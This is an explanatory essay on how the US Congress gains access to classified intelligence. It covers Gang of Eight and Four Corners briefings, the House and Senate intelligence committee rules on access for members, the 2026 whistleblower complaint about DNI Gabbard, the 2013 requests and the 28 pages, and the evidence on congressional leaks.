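A covert action is an operation to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad in which the United States means to hide its role. The president must approve each one with a "finding", normally written, that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. Section 3093 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, normally requires the president to report the finding in writing to both intelligence committees before the operation begins.

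Section 3093(c)(2) lets the president report a covert action finding only to the Gang of Eight if limiting access is "essential" to meet "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The president may also include other congressional leaders.

Congress created the option of briefing a smaller group in 1980, after President Jimmy Carter had told neither intelligence committee about the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, was reportedly furious, according to the Congressional Research Service. But he suggested that a president worried about telling the full committees could tell fewer members, so that "at least somebody" in the oversight system would know. Some of his colleagues thought Carter had been right to say nothing. When Congress revised the law in 1991, its negotiators wrote that if the president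 limited a briefing in this way, they expected the executive branch to similarly limit knowledge of the operation among its own officials.

A president who uses the option takes on several duties:

- to give a written statement of the reasons for limiting access, and to provide each committee's chair with a signed copy of the finding;
- to tell all the other members of both committees that the finding has gone only to the leaders, and to describe it in general terms as far as the reasons for secrecy allow;
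- to keep the statement of reasons and a record of which members of Congress received the finding, and when;
- within 180 days, to give every committee member access or to send the leaders a new statement that the limit is still essential.

Each new statement starts another 180 days, and the law sets no limit on renewals, so a president can keep the finding from the other members indefinitely. The law also doesn't provide for outside review of the reasons. But backbench members do learn that a finding exists and can press their chair about it.

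Congress added the 180-day review, the general description and the record of recipients in 2010. The House committee had wanted to widen notification to more members. The White House threatened to veto the bill if it did so, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*.

The signed copy of the finding is a small concession to committee custody, because each chair must receive one even when no other committee member outside the Gang of Eight may see the finding. The law does not specify where the chair keeps it. A president may also give no advance notice, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

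### The informal briefing of four

For other secrets, chiefly programmes that collect intelligence, agencies sometimes brief only the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. These briefings, known as "Four Corners" or, in the Congressional Research Service's account, "Gang of Four" briefings, are generally oral. Agencies used them before either committee existed, and in 2013 the Research Service found no basis for them in statute or in either committee's rules.

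The safeguards for Gang of Eight notice do not apply to Four Corners briefings. The president does not have to determine that secrecy is essential. Nobody has to write down reasons or tell the other members that a briefing took place, and the agency does not have to reconsider by any deadline.

What other committee members learn therefore depends largely on the four leaders. The service found no statute that clearly barred the leaders from telling committee colleagues what they had heard. Bayh recalled that he and Barry Goldwater, the committee's senior Republican, kept some matters to themselves and shared others with the full committee. But officials can also set the terms of the briefings. Silvestre Reyes, a former House chairman, said that during George W. Bush's presidency he could not bring a lawyer or a subject expert to them. One well-known set of limited briefings, in 2003, concerned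 warrantless surveillance.

Some critics call briefing only four leaders unlawful because no statute provides for it. Section 3092 requires agencies to inform the committees, and telling four leaders is not obviously the same thing. Officials who defend the practice cite the "due regard" wording. That defence is plausible for a short delay while lives are at risk. Leon Panetta, as the nominee to head the CIA, promised to discuss with the leaders when the full committees should be told. The defence is much weaker for a programme that runs for years, because nobody has to decide when the restriction ends.

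Supporters of limited briefings also argue that leaders who object to a programme can complain to the president or get Congress to cut off its funding. But cutting off the funding would require votes from colleagues who know nothing about the programme.

### Restricting papers a committee already holds

In the House, the executive branch also has some influence over a paper after the committee has received it. Rule 13(B) of the House Intelligence Committee lets the executive branch ask in writing for limits on access, "in accordance with existing law or policy". The chair, in consultation with the senior minority member, may then restrict what the committee's own members and staff can read. Rule 14(J) allows the same for members outside the committee and their staff. It also requires the committee to tell the agency that supplied a paper when any of them are allowed to read it.

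The chair can refuse a request to restrict access, but the rules do little to constrain a chair who wants to agree. The executive branch does not have to give reasons, and the senior minority member has no veto. The rules require no vote, no end date and no notice to the members who lose access. A president who limits a covert action finding must justify the limit again every 180 days, but a chair could agree to restrict an ordinary report permanently. The reference to "law or policy" is only a modest limit, since the executive branch writes much of the policy.

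The committee's registry may help members who lose access, because the published rule on it makes no exception for restricted papers. A member who found an entry but could not open the paper could question the chair or propose that the committee vote to waive the rule.

The Senate committee's published rules have no such provisions, so an agency that wants fewer readers there has to arrange this before handing anything over. The senators' stronger right of access may therefore give agencies a reason to bring papers only on a read-and-return basis.

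### The February 2026 complaint

In February 2026 congressional leaders read a whistleblower complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, on read-and-return terms. The complaint alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes, and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed, for political reasons, to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. Gabbard's office denied any wrongdoing.

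The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) describes the route for such complaints. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an "urgent concern" appears credible. If it does, the complaint goes to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If it does not, the employee may still take the complaint to the committees, but must follow the director's security guidance.

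Tamara Johnson, then the acting inspector general, decided in early June 2025 that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not tell whether they were credible. On June 9, after receiving new evidence, she found that the first allegation did not appear credible, but she still could not assess the second. The employee had already asked to go to Congress, and Johnson's office had requested the guidance from Gabbard's office on June 6. Gabbard gave final approval on January 30, 2026, almost eight months later.

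Fox, who had become inspector general in October, arranged to hand-deliver the complaint to the Gang of Eight. His letter to Congress specified a "read and return" review with no notes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’* (2026). Gabbard's general counsel, Jack Dever, described the same terms to the employee's lawyers, who quoted him in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026). Afterwards the complaint went back to a safe.

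Although notes were banned, not every leader had to read the complaint alone. Newsday reported that the inspector general's office confirmed that some lawmakers and their staff had read copies on Monday, February 2, and that others would do so on Wednesday. Bertrand (2026), in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, instead dated the leaders' access to Tuesday.

They read an incomplete version of the complaint. Klepper (2026), in *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*, reports that Senator Mark Warner, the Senate committee's vice chairman, described it as heavily redacted. Tom Cotton and Rick Crawford, the Republican chairmen of the two intelligence committees, concluded that the complaint was not credible. Andrew Bakaj, a lawyer for the employee, replied that nobody could reasonably reach that conclusion from such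 a heavily redacted version.

Fox explained the strict terms by saying that the underlying intelligence report was the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent concern. The originating agency would ordinarily have limited such a report to oral briefings of the Gang of Eight. By that standard the leaders had fairly good access, since they were given a text to read.

But the limit came from the agency's own security guidance. Press accounts described the intelligence as an intercepted conversation between two foreign nationals about someone close to President Trump. If so, it was not a covert action finding, so the law's requirements for written reasons, notice to other members and a review after 180 days did not apply. Whistleblower Aid also argued that the law entitled its client to go to the intelligence committees directly, and on February 11 the group was still waiting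 for guidance on how to do that. Dever maintained that ODNI had met its duty to notify Congress.

After reading the complaint, members of the Gang of Eight asked to see the intelligence report behind it. Gabbard's office told them it could not provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege", a president's claimed right to keep some communications from Congress and the courts. Warner and Jim Himes, the House committee's senior Democrat, called this unprecedented in a letter of February 24 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026).

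Warner and Himes wrote that agencies had long given the committees intelligence reports on request, and that executive privilege typically protects the deliberations of presidents and their senior advisers. According to press reports, the conversation was about Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law, who held no senior post in the administration. They could not confirm from the redacted complaint that it was about him. They asked whether the president had asserted the privilege himself and, if not, who had.

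The refusal shows how much custody matters. Section 3091(e) could not settle the dispute, because executive privilege is a constitutional claim. The leaders had no copy of the report. If the House committee had already held one, the executive branch would have had to ask Crawford to restrict it. He might well have agreed, since he had dismissed the complaint as an attempt to smear Gabbard. The Senate committee's rules would not have let Cotton restrict a report that the committee had already received.

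Warner accused Gabbard of trying to bury the complaint and argued that the law required her to send it within 21 days. Gabbard replied that this deadline applied only to complaints that were both urgent and credible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint* (2026). She added that the inspector general had held the complaint throughout, and that she had first seen it two weeks earlier, when she reviewed it to give the guidance. She said it had to stay in a safe because the employee had put highly sensitive intelligence in it. The employee's lawyers disputed this, saying that their client's first submission, in April 2025, was a single page with no compartmented information, and that investigators had asked for the rest.

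Fox blamed the complexity of the classification, the government shutdown that began in October and the change of inspector general. His office had asked Gabbard's lawyers about the guidance at least once a month. When he raised it with Gabbard on December 4, she said her previous acting general counsel had never mentioned it.

Gabbard was probably right about the 21-day deadline, because the inspector general's description of the process applies it only to complaints that appear credible. But this does not excuse the wait for guidance, and by her own account her office had failed to pass on the request. Dever said the law sets no deadline for guidance in such cases. The employee's lawyers answered that Congress cannot have meant the wait to be endless. The law therefore let the subject of a complaint control when Congress could read it, without ever having to refuse access.

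Fox told the House committee in June 2026 that this was a wider problem. His office had received 52 urgent concern complaints in five fiscal years, and his review of how it had handled them found "systemic delays and coordination problems". He said much of the difficulty in his investigations came from the agencies' control of their own systems, staff and records. He had a reason to stress the obstacles, because he was asking Congress for more powers. But if an inspector general with a legal right of direct access has trouble getting records from the agencies, legislators who depend on the same agencies to bring them papers are likely to have more. A statutory deadline for security guidance would shorten some of these delays, even if the agencies kept the papers.

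## The case for access by every member, and how non-committee members apply

Most members of Congress never see the papers, whether a committee or an agency keeps them. Supporters of access for every member object that these members still have to vote on what the papers describe. Members pass the laws that authorise surveillance and approve the agencies' budgets, and voters can hold them responsible for the results.

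### Voting on secret programmes

The argument gained force in June 2013, when newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The documents showed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks. The law's public text did not describe any such programme. The authority came from secret orders of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court), which had interpreted the law broadly. A legislator could therefore read the law before voting to renew it and still not know how the government was using it. According to The Intercept (2015), several lawmakers, including Senator Richard Blumenthal, had been unaware of the bulk collection.

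Representative Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, said in a Guardian report reprinted by Common Dreams (2013) that his job included deciding whether to fund these programmes, and that he had sworn an oath to protect the Constitution. Without basic information, he said, "I'm not able to do my job". *Congressional Oversight of National Security Reform Agenda* (2014) argues that Congress as a whole cannot perform its constitutional duty of oversight unless each legislator has access to "sufficient information".

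How much information a member needs depends on the vote. To vote on a surveillance programme, a member needs to know roughly what it collects, what it costs and why the government thinks it is lawful, but rarely needs to read what a particular informant reported last week. The argument for giving every member access is therefore strong for court opinions and budgets, and much weaker for raw reports that could expose a source.

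Supporters of wider access also complain that the committees can keep information from other members. Before the House voted in 2011 to renew parts of the Patriot Act, the administration wrote a letter about the NSA's surveillance that it wanted to make available to every member. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, the House intelligence committee reportedly withheld the letter, so some members voted without seeing it. (The ACLU dates the renewal to 2013, but it was in 2011.) Ackerman (2013), in *Intelligence committee urged to explain if they withheld crucial NSA document*, reported that a Republican congressman and government ethics watchdogs were demanding an explanation from Mike Rogers, the committee's chairman.

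If the account is right, the executive branch was willing to inform more members than the committee was. This is awkward for supporters of committee custody, who say the committee reads on behalf of the rest of the chamber.

### Who owns a committee's records

A House rule seems to give every member the access these supporters want. Under clause 2(e) of Rule XI, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' manual, all committee records are "the property of the House", and each member "shall have access thereto". The provision originated in a 1946 law reorganising Congress and has been in the House's standing rules since 1953. The House readopted its rules, with amendments, on January 3, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*.

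The right is narrower than it looks. Since 1977 members outside the Ethics Committee have needed that committee's permission to see its records about anyone's conduct. Any committee may make members read its records in its own rooms. Speakers of the House have also limited the right through their rulings:

- In 1957 Sam Rayburn ruled that it does not entitle a member to photocopies. In 1960 he added that members may not bring a committee's records to the front of the House chamber unless the committee agrees.
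- In 1977 Thomas "Tip" O'Neill ruled that members may examine material from closed sessions only in committee rooms. The right of access does not let them copy it or take personal notes.
- In 1980 O'Neill ruled that the right does not necessarily cover records that an executive agency still holds and has merely let a committee's members examine under limited conditions.

The 1980 ruling matters most for the dispute over custody. If an official brings a paper for an hour and takes it away, it may never become a committee record, and the rest of the House would then have no claim to it under clause 2(e). Supporters of access for every member therefore have a reason to prefer that the committee, rather than the executive branch, keep the papers, even if they think the committee is too slow to share them.

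The House can also vote to suspend the right for particular papers. In September 1998 it restricted members' access to material from the independent counsel about possible grounds for impeaching President Bill Clinton.

The largest exception is for the intelligence committee. The general rules on committee records apply to it only where they do not conflict with clause 11 of House Rule X, which governs the committee. Clause 11(g)(3) forbids members and staff to pass on classified information about lawful intelligence activities that the committee has decided not to publish. It also requires the committee to make this information available to other committees and members, "under such regulations as it may prescribe".

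A supporter of wide access can read the word "shall" as creating a duty to share, with the regulations covering only practical details such as where members sit. But the committee writes those regulations itself, so the duty does not constrain it much. Under the narrower reading in a note in the House's manual, outsiders may see the committee's classified information only when the committee authorises it.

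Supporters could also point to the word "lawful" in clause 11(g)(3). A member looking for evidence that an agency broke the law could claim that the clause's ban does not apply. The committee's own rules do not allow that argument, because they restrict all the classified information the committee receives.

### The committee's reply

Defenders of the House committee can accept that its records belong to the House and still deny that every member has a legal right to read them. The House adopted clause 11 by majority vote and readopts its rules every two years. If most members wanted to read the committee's papers freely, they could change the clause on the first day of a new Congress. This is a convincing answer to the claim of legal right, but it does not address the complaint that members vote without knowing enough, because the majority can keep a rule that leaves members who object to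 it badly informed too.

The committee also has to protect its bargain with the agencies, which send papers on the understanding that few people will read them. *NSA info withheld from members of Congress* (Peterson, 2013) reports that the committee offered another answer in 2013, that members can ask for a briefing. A briefing can explain what a programme does without exposing every detail of how it works, which would be enough for many votes. But Griffith wanted to read a court's orders. A briefing would not have been enough for him, because a briefer chooses what to include and a lawyer who wants to test a court's reasoning has to see it.

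Under Rule 14(D) of the House Intelligence Committee, any of its members may also ask the committee to take a matter to the whole House. The committee must then meet as soon as practicable and weigh, among other things, the effect on national defence and whether sensitive sources are involved. If it decides by record vote that the matter requires the House's attention, it considers whether to seek an immediate closed session of the House or to start the procedure for publishing the information. A closed session could put a secret before all the representatives at once, with equal debating time for each party. But someone on the committee has to see the problem first, and critics of the committee doubt that its members always will.

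### Applying to the House committee

Under Rule 14(C), a representative who is not on the committee must apply in writing to read one of its papers or to attend a closed hearing without taking part. The request must state "with specificity" the justification and the need for access. Being specific is hard because only the committee's members and staff can see its registry of papers. An outsider may have to describe a document they know of only from a newspaper or a colleague's hint.

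Before the committee acts on the request, it must consult the Director of National Intelligence and any other officials the chair considers necessary. The director has no veto. But the director does learn which member is asking, and about what, before the committee has decided anything. The committee must also consider four factors:

- how sensitive the information is to national defence or to the confidential conduct of foreign relations;
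- how likely it is that someone will disclose it, directly or indirectly;
- the member's "jurisdictional interest", meaning the connection between the request and the work of the member's own committees;
- any other concerns, "constitutional or otherwise", that may affect the public interest.

None of the four factors is that the member will have to vote on the subject. A member could raise an upcoming vote under the fourth, but the third favours members whose committees deal with the matter over those who only have a vote on the floor. The second lets the committee judge the applicant as well as the document, so two members who ask for the same page can get different answers. The rules do not require the committee to give either of them reasons.

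The committee then decides by record vote. It can approve all or part of the request, refuse it, or supply the information in another form, such as a summary. It can also make the information available to every member of the House, so one representative's request could lead to access for all of them. A third of the committee's members make a quorum for this kind of business. The House allows the committee up to 25 members. At that size, nine members would be enough to meet, and five votes would be enough to decide.

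The committee must consider each request "at the earliest practicable opportunity", but it has no deadline. It holds a regular business meeting once a month, which the chair can cancel. A member who asks for a document two weeks before a vote may not get an answer until after the vote, even if the committee follows its rules.

A member who disagrees with the decision must notify the committee in writing. The committee then reconsiders the matter and decides by another record vote what further action to take, "if any". The same people therefore decide both the original request and the appeal, and Rule 14 provides no further appeal to the House or the Speaker.

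Once the committee has let one non-committee member see a piece of information, the chair and the senior minority member can jointly decide later requests for it in the same Congress, without a committee vote. If they disagree, the request goes to the full committee.

Even a successful applicant may not see the most closely guarded material. When the committee shares information under Rule 14(C), it should take "all necessary steps" to exclude anything about controlled access programmes, special access programmes and "similarly restricted" information, a broad phrase that the published rules do not define. This route is therefore least likely to help a member who suspects that a programme has escaped scrutiny because so few people know about it.

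### An easier route for other committees' leaders

The intelligence committee's chair, after consulting its senior minority member, may let the chairs and senior minority members of other House committees read papers or attend closed sessions related to their own committees' legislative work. This requires no committee vote, and the chair can invite them without waiting for a request. The same four factors apply, and the chair must consult the Director of National Intelligence. Each of these leaders can also have a cleared aide from the committee's staff, one for the majority and one for the minority. Ordinary members who apply get no such aide, and the House does not let personal aides hold clearances with SCI access.

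Rules 14(A) and 14(B) give the leaders of the Armed Services Committee and of the Appropriations subcommittee on defence a separate route to access. The intelligence committee's chair may admit them to closed hearings and briefings and let them see classified information connected with those sessions. The instruction to exclude special access programmes covers only sharing under Rule 14(C), so it does not apply to them. This makes sense, since these two panels write the main defence bills. The chair may also demand access to the two panels' classified sessions in return, which a backbencher could not offer.

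Under the text of the rule, the committee decides an ordinary member's first request for access. The chair decides requests from leaders of other committees, in consultation with the senior minority member. The Congressional Research Service describes this second procedure as if it applied to non-committee members generally.

### Conditions on the reader

The committee's security director gives outsiders the rules before they read anything. Each reader must sign an acknowledgement and agree to comply, and the committee keeps the signed copy.

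The security director also keeps a log of who received access, exactly what they received, when the committee provided it and when access will end. If the paper came from an executive agency, the committee must tell that agency that it has given access to someone outside the committee. The rule neither requires nor forbids naming the reader. This notice and the consultation beforehand let agencies follow much of what outside members read about them. A member investigating an agency might reasonably dislike this, but for the agency it is a condition of trusting the committee with the paper.

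Members from outside the committee may take notes, but under Rule 14(G) the notes remain committee information and stay in the committee's possession. The committee can vote to let an outside member store the notes or the classified information, temporarily or permanently. The security director must first make sure the member can store it properly. The House requires Top Secret papers to be kept in a SCIF, which an ordinary member's office is unlikely to have, so the exception is probably more useful for material classified below Top Secret.

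Clause 11(g)(3) also bars members from outside the committee from disclosing what they learn, except in a closed session of the House. A member who finds something alarming cannot mention it in open debate, even to explain a vote. If the Ethics Committee finds a significant breach, it must report to the House and recommend action, which may include censure, removal from a committee or expulsion.

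### Looser rules elsewhere in Congress

The Senate intelligence committee has no comparable application process. Under its Rule 9.7(b), printed in the Congressional Record, committee members and staff may share classified information with other senators and their staff without prior approval if three conditions hold. The recipient must have the right clearance or, like senators, have access by virtue of their office. The recipient must also need the information for an official governmental purpose. Finally, the committee member or staffer must be sharing it in the routine course of the committee's legislative or oversight work.

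A senator outside the committee thus needs only one willing colleague on it, whereas a representative needs a majority of the House committee. This is a large practical difference, especially for a member of the minority party. The Senate rule also makes expert help easier to get, because committee members can share a compartmented paper with a colleague's aide if the aide has SCI access. But the rule only permits sharing, so an outside senator has no right to read anything and no procedure for demanding an answer if everyone on the committee says no.

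The Senate committee's record-keeping requirements are also lighter. When the committee makes classified material available to another senator, Rule 9.5 requires a notice, which may be spoken, about the duty to protect it. The security director must record what the committee shared and with whom. The rule contains nothing about a signed agreement, notes or telling the originating agency. It may not cover one senator privately describing a report to another in a secure room, since it refers to material that the committee makes available.

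The Senate is stricter about one document, the classified annex to the committee's report on the annual intelligence authorisation bill. Under Rule 9.7(c), the annex may go only to the executive branch, the House intelligence committee, and members and staff of the Senate Appropriations Committee who need it to pass a spending or authorisation bill. Anyone else, including another senator, needs the approval of the chair and vice chair, or of the two staff directors acting for them.

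This exception is hard to reconcile with the argument from voting. Every senator may vote on the intelligence bill, yet most of them can see an ordinary intelligence report more easily than the annex that explains the bill's secret parts. The likely justification is that the annex gathers the details of many secret programmes in one place, so a single leak could do unusual damage. That would be a good reason to keep the annex in the committee's SCIF, but a weaker reason to stop a senator from going there to read the part that concerns a coming vote.

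The House Armed Services Committee comes closer to open access than the intelligence committee, which keeps its papers closed unless it votes to open them. Armed Services Rule 20(b), which the Congressional Research Service quotes, is meant to "ensure access" to classified information for any member of the House who has asked to review it. The rule refers to clearances and need-to-know, so it does not guarantee every member access to everything, but the default is that a member who asks will get to read.

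The Armed Services Committee's subjects include the Defense Department's tactical intelligence, so its work overlaps with the intelligence committee's. A representative could find similar military secrets easier to read in one committee's rooms than in the other's. The House evidently accepts that classified papers can be widely accessible, but it makes an exception for the intelligence committee, whose papers more often come from secret sources.

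### The surveillance requests of 2013

Griffith and Alan Grayson, a Florida Democrat, tested the House committee's procedure in the weeks after Snowden's disclosures. The main account is the Guardian report by Glenn Greenwald. He had published many of Snowden's documents and was a fierce critic of the NSA, but he based the report on letters and emails that the two members gave him, so the sequence of events does not depend much on his opinions.

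Grayson wrote to the committee on June 19, 2013, asking for FISA court opinions and documents about PRISM, an NSA programme that obtained communications from American internet companies. Rogers replied that the committee had refused by voice vote. Grayson then asked Dutch Ruppersberger, the committee's senior Democrat, and Ruppersberger said he was unaware of any committee action on the request, according to Techdirt's *Rep. Mike Rogers Blocking Other Congressional Reps From Access To Info*. When Grayson's office asked how each member had voted, the committee said that seven Democrats and nine Republicans had attended the July 18 business meeting and that the transcript was classified, Common Dreams reported.

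Griffith first wrote on June 25, asking for FISA court orders, and sent more requests in July. In late July the House was about to vote on an amendment by Representative Justin Amash to stop the bulk collection of phone records. Griffith asked the committee to hurry so that he could cast an informed vote, but got no reply. The amendment failed by 205 votes to 217. The Intercept reported that Griffith was able to read some material only after more than 100 days. That would have been October at the earliest, more than two months after the vote.

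The present rules would have helped Grayson more than Griffith. They require more than a voice vote, and the chair must post each member's vote online. Grayson would have known who had refused him, and Ruppersberger would almost certainly have known about the decision. But Griffith's problem was delay, and the rules still set no deadline. A committee that met every month could have answered him before the vote on the amendment, but one that wanted to avoid the question could have waited without clearly breaking the present rule.

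A deadline for answering requests, shorter when the House is about to vote on the subject, would address this without obliging the committee to grant any of them. The committee would have to hold some extra meetings, and it might refuse more requests hastily.

### The 28 pages

The other test involved an old document that Congress had written. In 2002 the two intelligence committees completed a joint inquiry into the September 11 attacks. When their report became public in 2003, President George W. Bush's administration withheld 28 pages about possible foreign government support for the hijackers. That year 46 senators asked Bush to declassify the pages, according to Florida Bulldog (2014), an investigative news site. Representatives who wanted to read them had to ask the House committee.

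Some did, and reading the pages led them to campaign for their release. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, urged every member of Congress to read the pages and said that releasing them would not threaten national security. By late 2014 he was one of 21 co-sponsors of a resolution by Walter Jones that called on President Obama to release them. Members who had read the pages could argue publicly about whether they should stay secret without revealing what they contained. This is a benefit of wider access, because a judgement from outside the committee is more credible than an agency's assurance about its own secrets.

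On December 1, 2014, the committee refused, by a vote of 8 to 4, to let Grayson read the pages. *Intel Committee Prevents House Rep from Reading the 28 Pages* (2014), an article on a website that campaigned for their release, called this the first known refusal. One Democrat, Mike Thompson, voted with the Republicans, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Notice of Committee Votes from the Business Meeting of December 1, 2014* (2014), although press reports called it a party-line decision.

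At the same meeting the committee voted 12 to 0 to grant requests from eleven other members. The eleven included Griffith and Amash, who had both pressed the committee for information in 2013. The notice refers only to "certain Committee documents", so it does not show whether the eleven had asked for the 28 pages.

Refusals seem to have been unusual that year. The House Intelligence Committee approved a request from Massie in January without opposition, according to its *Notice of Committee Votes from Business Meeting of January 14, 2014* (2014). It approved requests from five members in March, according to its *Notice of Committee Votes from the Business Meeting of March 6, 2014* (2014), and from two more in May, according to its *Full Committee Business Meeting May 8, 2014* (2014). Including the eleven in December, the committee admitted 19 members with no votes against. The procedure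 looks forbidding on paper but can be routine for most members who use it, though these figures do not show how long they waited or how many members never applied.

In *Grayson to Submit New Request to Read 28 Secret Pages on 9/11*, Grayson called the committee's refusal "politics, pure and simple". He blamed committee members who disliked his opposition to domestic surveillance, and planned to apply again in the next Congress. The committee's notice gives no reason. If the pages were safe for Massie to read, their sensitivity alone cannot explain the refusal, so the decision was probably about Grayson himself. The rules allow this because the committee must consider how likely a disclosure is, but they do not require it to say whether it refused him for that reason or because members found him a nuisance. Congress published the pages, with some redactions, in July 2016.

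## Do legislators and their staff leak what they read?

When the House Intelligence Committee decides whether an outside member may read a paper, it must consider how likely a disclosure is, but it has little evidence. Most limits on reading assume that more readers mean more leaks, which must be true to some degree. But executive branch officials have usually read the paper too, often in larger numbers, so the relevant risk is the amount that legislators and their aides add. Estimating that would require knowing who leaked each document and how many people in each branch had access to it. Investigators rarely find the leaker, and no one routinely publishes the number of readers.

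### Four cases from Congress

The source of the most famous leak blamed on Congress is still unknown. In January 1976 the House voted to withhold the final report of its temporary intelligence committee, chaired by Representative Otis Pike, until the president had cleared it. Daniel Schorr, a CBS reporter, already had a copy and gave it to the Village Voice, a New York newspaper, which printed long extracts in February. The House ethics committee investigated for months but never identified the source, whom Schorr refused to name. The CIA had received a draft for review, so the source may not have worked for Congress.

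Senator Patrick Leahy's case is clearer, because he admitted the leak. He was vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee when it drafted a report on the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. The committee voted not to release the draft, but Leahy let an NBC reporter look at it. He left the committee in early 1987 and explained why that July. The draft was unclassified, so he broke the committee's confidence but did not leak classified information.

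In March 1995 Representative Robert Torricelli, a Democrat on the House intelligence committee, announced that a Guatemalan colonel who had been a paid CIA informant was linked to the killings of an American innkeeper and a rebel commander married to an American lawyer. Torricelli's source was Richard Nuccio, the State Department official whose case led to the Office of Legal Counsel's 1996 opinion. The House ethics committee investigated Torricelli but did not punish him, citing ambiguity in the House's new secrecy oath. Nuccio lost his access to classified information. The CIA dismissed two officers over its conduct in Guatemala, which suggests that the intelligence committees should have heard about the matter much earlier.

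In 2017 the FBI found that James Wolfe, the Senate committee's security director, had been in extensive contact with a journalist who covered national security. He pleaded guilty in October 2018 to lying to FBI agents about his contacts with reporters, and a judge sentenced him to two months in prison. Prosecutors never charged him with disclosing classified information.

Four known cases in more than forty years don't show that Congress keeps secrets well, because a careful leaker would not be among them. These cases came to light because Schorr's copy appeared in print, Leahy confessed, Torricelli spoke openly and Wolfe left phone records. They also differ too much to give a rate. In one the source is unknown, in another the document was unclassified, and the only conviction was for lying.

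Recent accusations against people in the executive branch are at least as easy to find. In October 2026 prosecutors charged James Comey, a former FBI director, over a leak to the New York Times ten years earlier (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information*). His lawyers say he is innocent. Later that month the FBI arrested a contractor accused of giving defence information to someone who posted classified material online (Justice Department, *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information*, 2026). In November Caputo reported that a dismissed Army general had been accused of being a source for two newspapers (*Fired general accused of being source for Wall Street Journal, NYT*, 2026).

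None of this shows that a legislator is less likely to leak than an executive branch official. Far more people hold clearances in the executive branch than in Congress, so it would produce more leakers even if people in both branches leaked at the same rate. The executive branch also decides which leaks to investigate. But these accusations suggest that keeping a paper from Congress would leave much of the risk of a leak.

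### The search for the 2017 leakers

In the spring and summer of 2017, CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post published classified information, some of it top secret/sensitive compartmented information (TS/SCI). The Justice Department opened four investigations but charged no one with the leaks. *A Review of the Department of Justice’s Issuance of Compulsory Process* (2024), by the department's Office of the Inspector General, examines how prosecutors obtained the records of legislators, aides and reporters during those investigations.

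In the two investigations of Washington Post articles, prosecutors used subpoenas and similar orders to seek records of two members of Congress and 43 people who were congressional aides when the articles appeared. With one exception, they sought only "non-content" records, such as account details and the times and numbers of calls. They did not need a supervisor's approval, because the Justice Department had no clear policy on obtaining such records from phone and internet companies. The policy on reporters required prosecutors to try other reasonable means first, so they sought congressional records about three years before seeking reporters' records.

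Most of the aides became suspects only because they had been given lawful access to the information shortly before it appeared in the press. MPR News' *Trump-era Justice Department subpoenaed congressional staffers, watchdog finds* (2024) quotes the review as saying they were suspected "for nothing more than performing constitutionally authorized oversight".

Both members of Congress were Democrats. Representatives Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell, who sat on the House intelligence committee, had already acknowledged that the Justice Department subpoenaed Apple for their data, according to The Intercept (2024). Of the aides, 21 worked for Democrats, 20 worked for Republicans and two held nonpartisan posts. The aides included Kash Patel, later President Trump's FBI director, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ admonished for subpoenaing records of aides and reporters, including Patel*.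 The inspector general found no evidence that the career prosecutors had acted from political or retaliatory motives.

The prosecutors had some reason to look at Congress. One of the two Washington Post leaks concerned the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. About 155 people had or might have had access to the information. Investigators began with executive branch employees, then learned that the department had let at least six members and 22 aides read some of it. Hours after members and aides read it, one of the article's reporters asked the FBI for comment on related classified information. Executive branch staff, however, had had access to the information for much longer.

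The timing is evidence that the leak came from Congress, but it is weaker than it looks. If all 155 people had been equally likely to leak, the chance that the leaker was among the 28 in Congress would have been about 18 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that the timing was five times as likely if the source was in Congress as if the source was an official. The chance would then rise to about 52 per cent (28 × 5 ÷ (28 × 5 + 127)), but the average for each of the 28 would still be less than 2 per cent. The timing could justify asking questions of Congress as a group, but it was very weak evidence against any particular aide.

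The timing also has explanations that don't implicate Congress. Agencies often send papers to Congress because a subject is already in the news, when reporters are asking about it anyway. An official who wants to leak a paper may prefer to wait until Congress has read it, because there would then be more suspects.

The second Washington Post investigation shows that such evidence can badly mislead. Well over 200 people had access to the leaked information. Records showed that a senior committee aide had visited the room where Congress could read it, and that the aide's phone had been in contact with numbers used by all three reporters on the story. A colleague also told the FBI that the aide was a likely source. Prosecutors obtained warrants for the aide's Apple and Google accounts, including the contents of messages. They did not interview the aide until mid-2020, when they concluded that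 the aide "likely did not leak". Phone records confirmed the aide's account that contact with two of the reporters had begun well before the leak. When questioned more closely, the colleague had little to support the accusations.

Investigators also interviewed more than 96 current and former employees of the department and the intelligence agencies about this leak and related ones, and reviewed over 75,000 text messages from FBI phones, but they did not find the source. In the CNN case, an agent said that the reporter's wording suggested a source outside Congress. An agent on the New York Times case said that nobody from Congress was among the suspects. The evidence from the four leaks does not show that Congress was the main source, but it does not rule Congress out as a source either.

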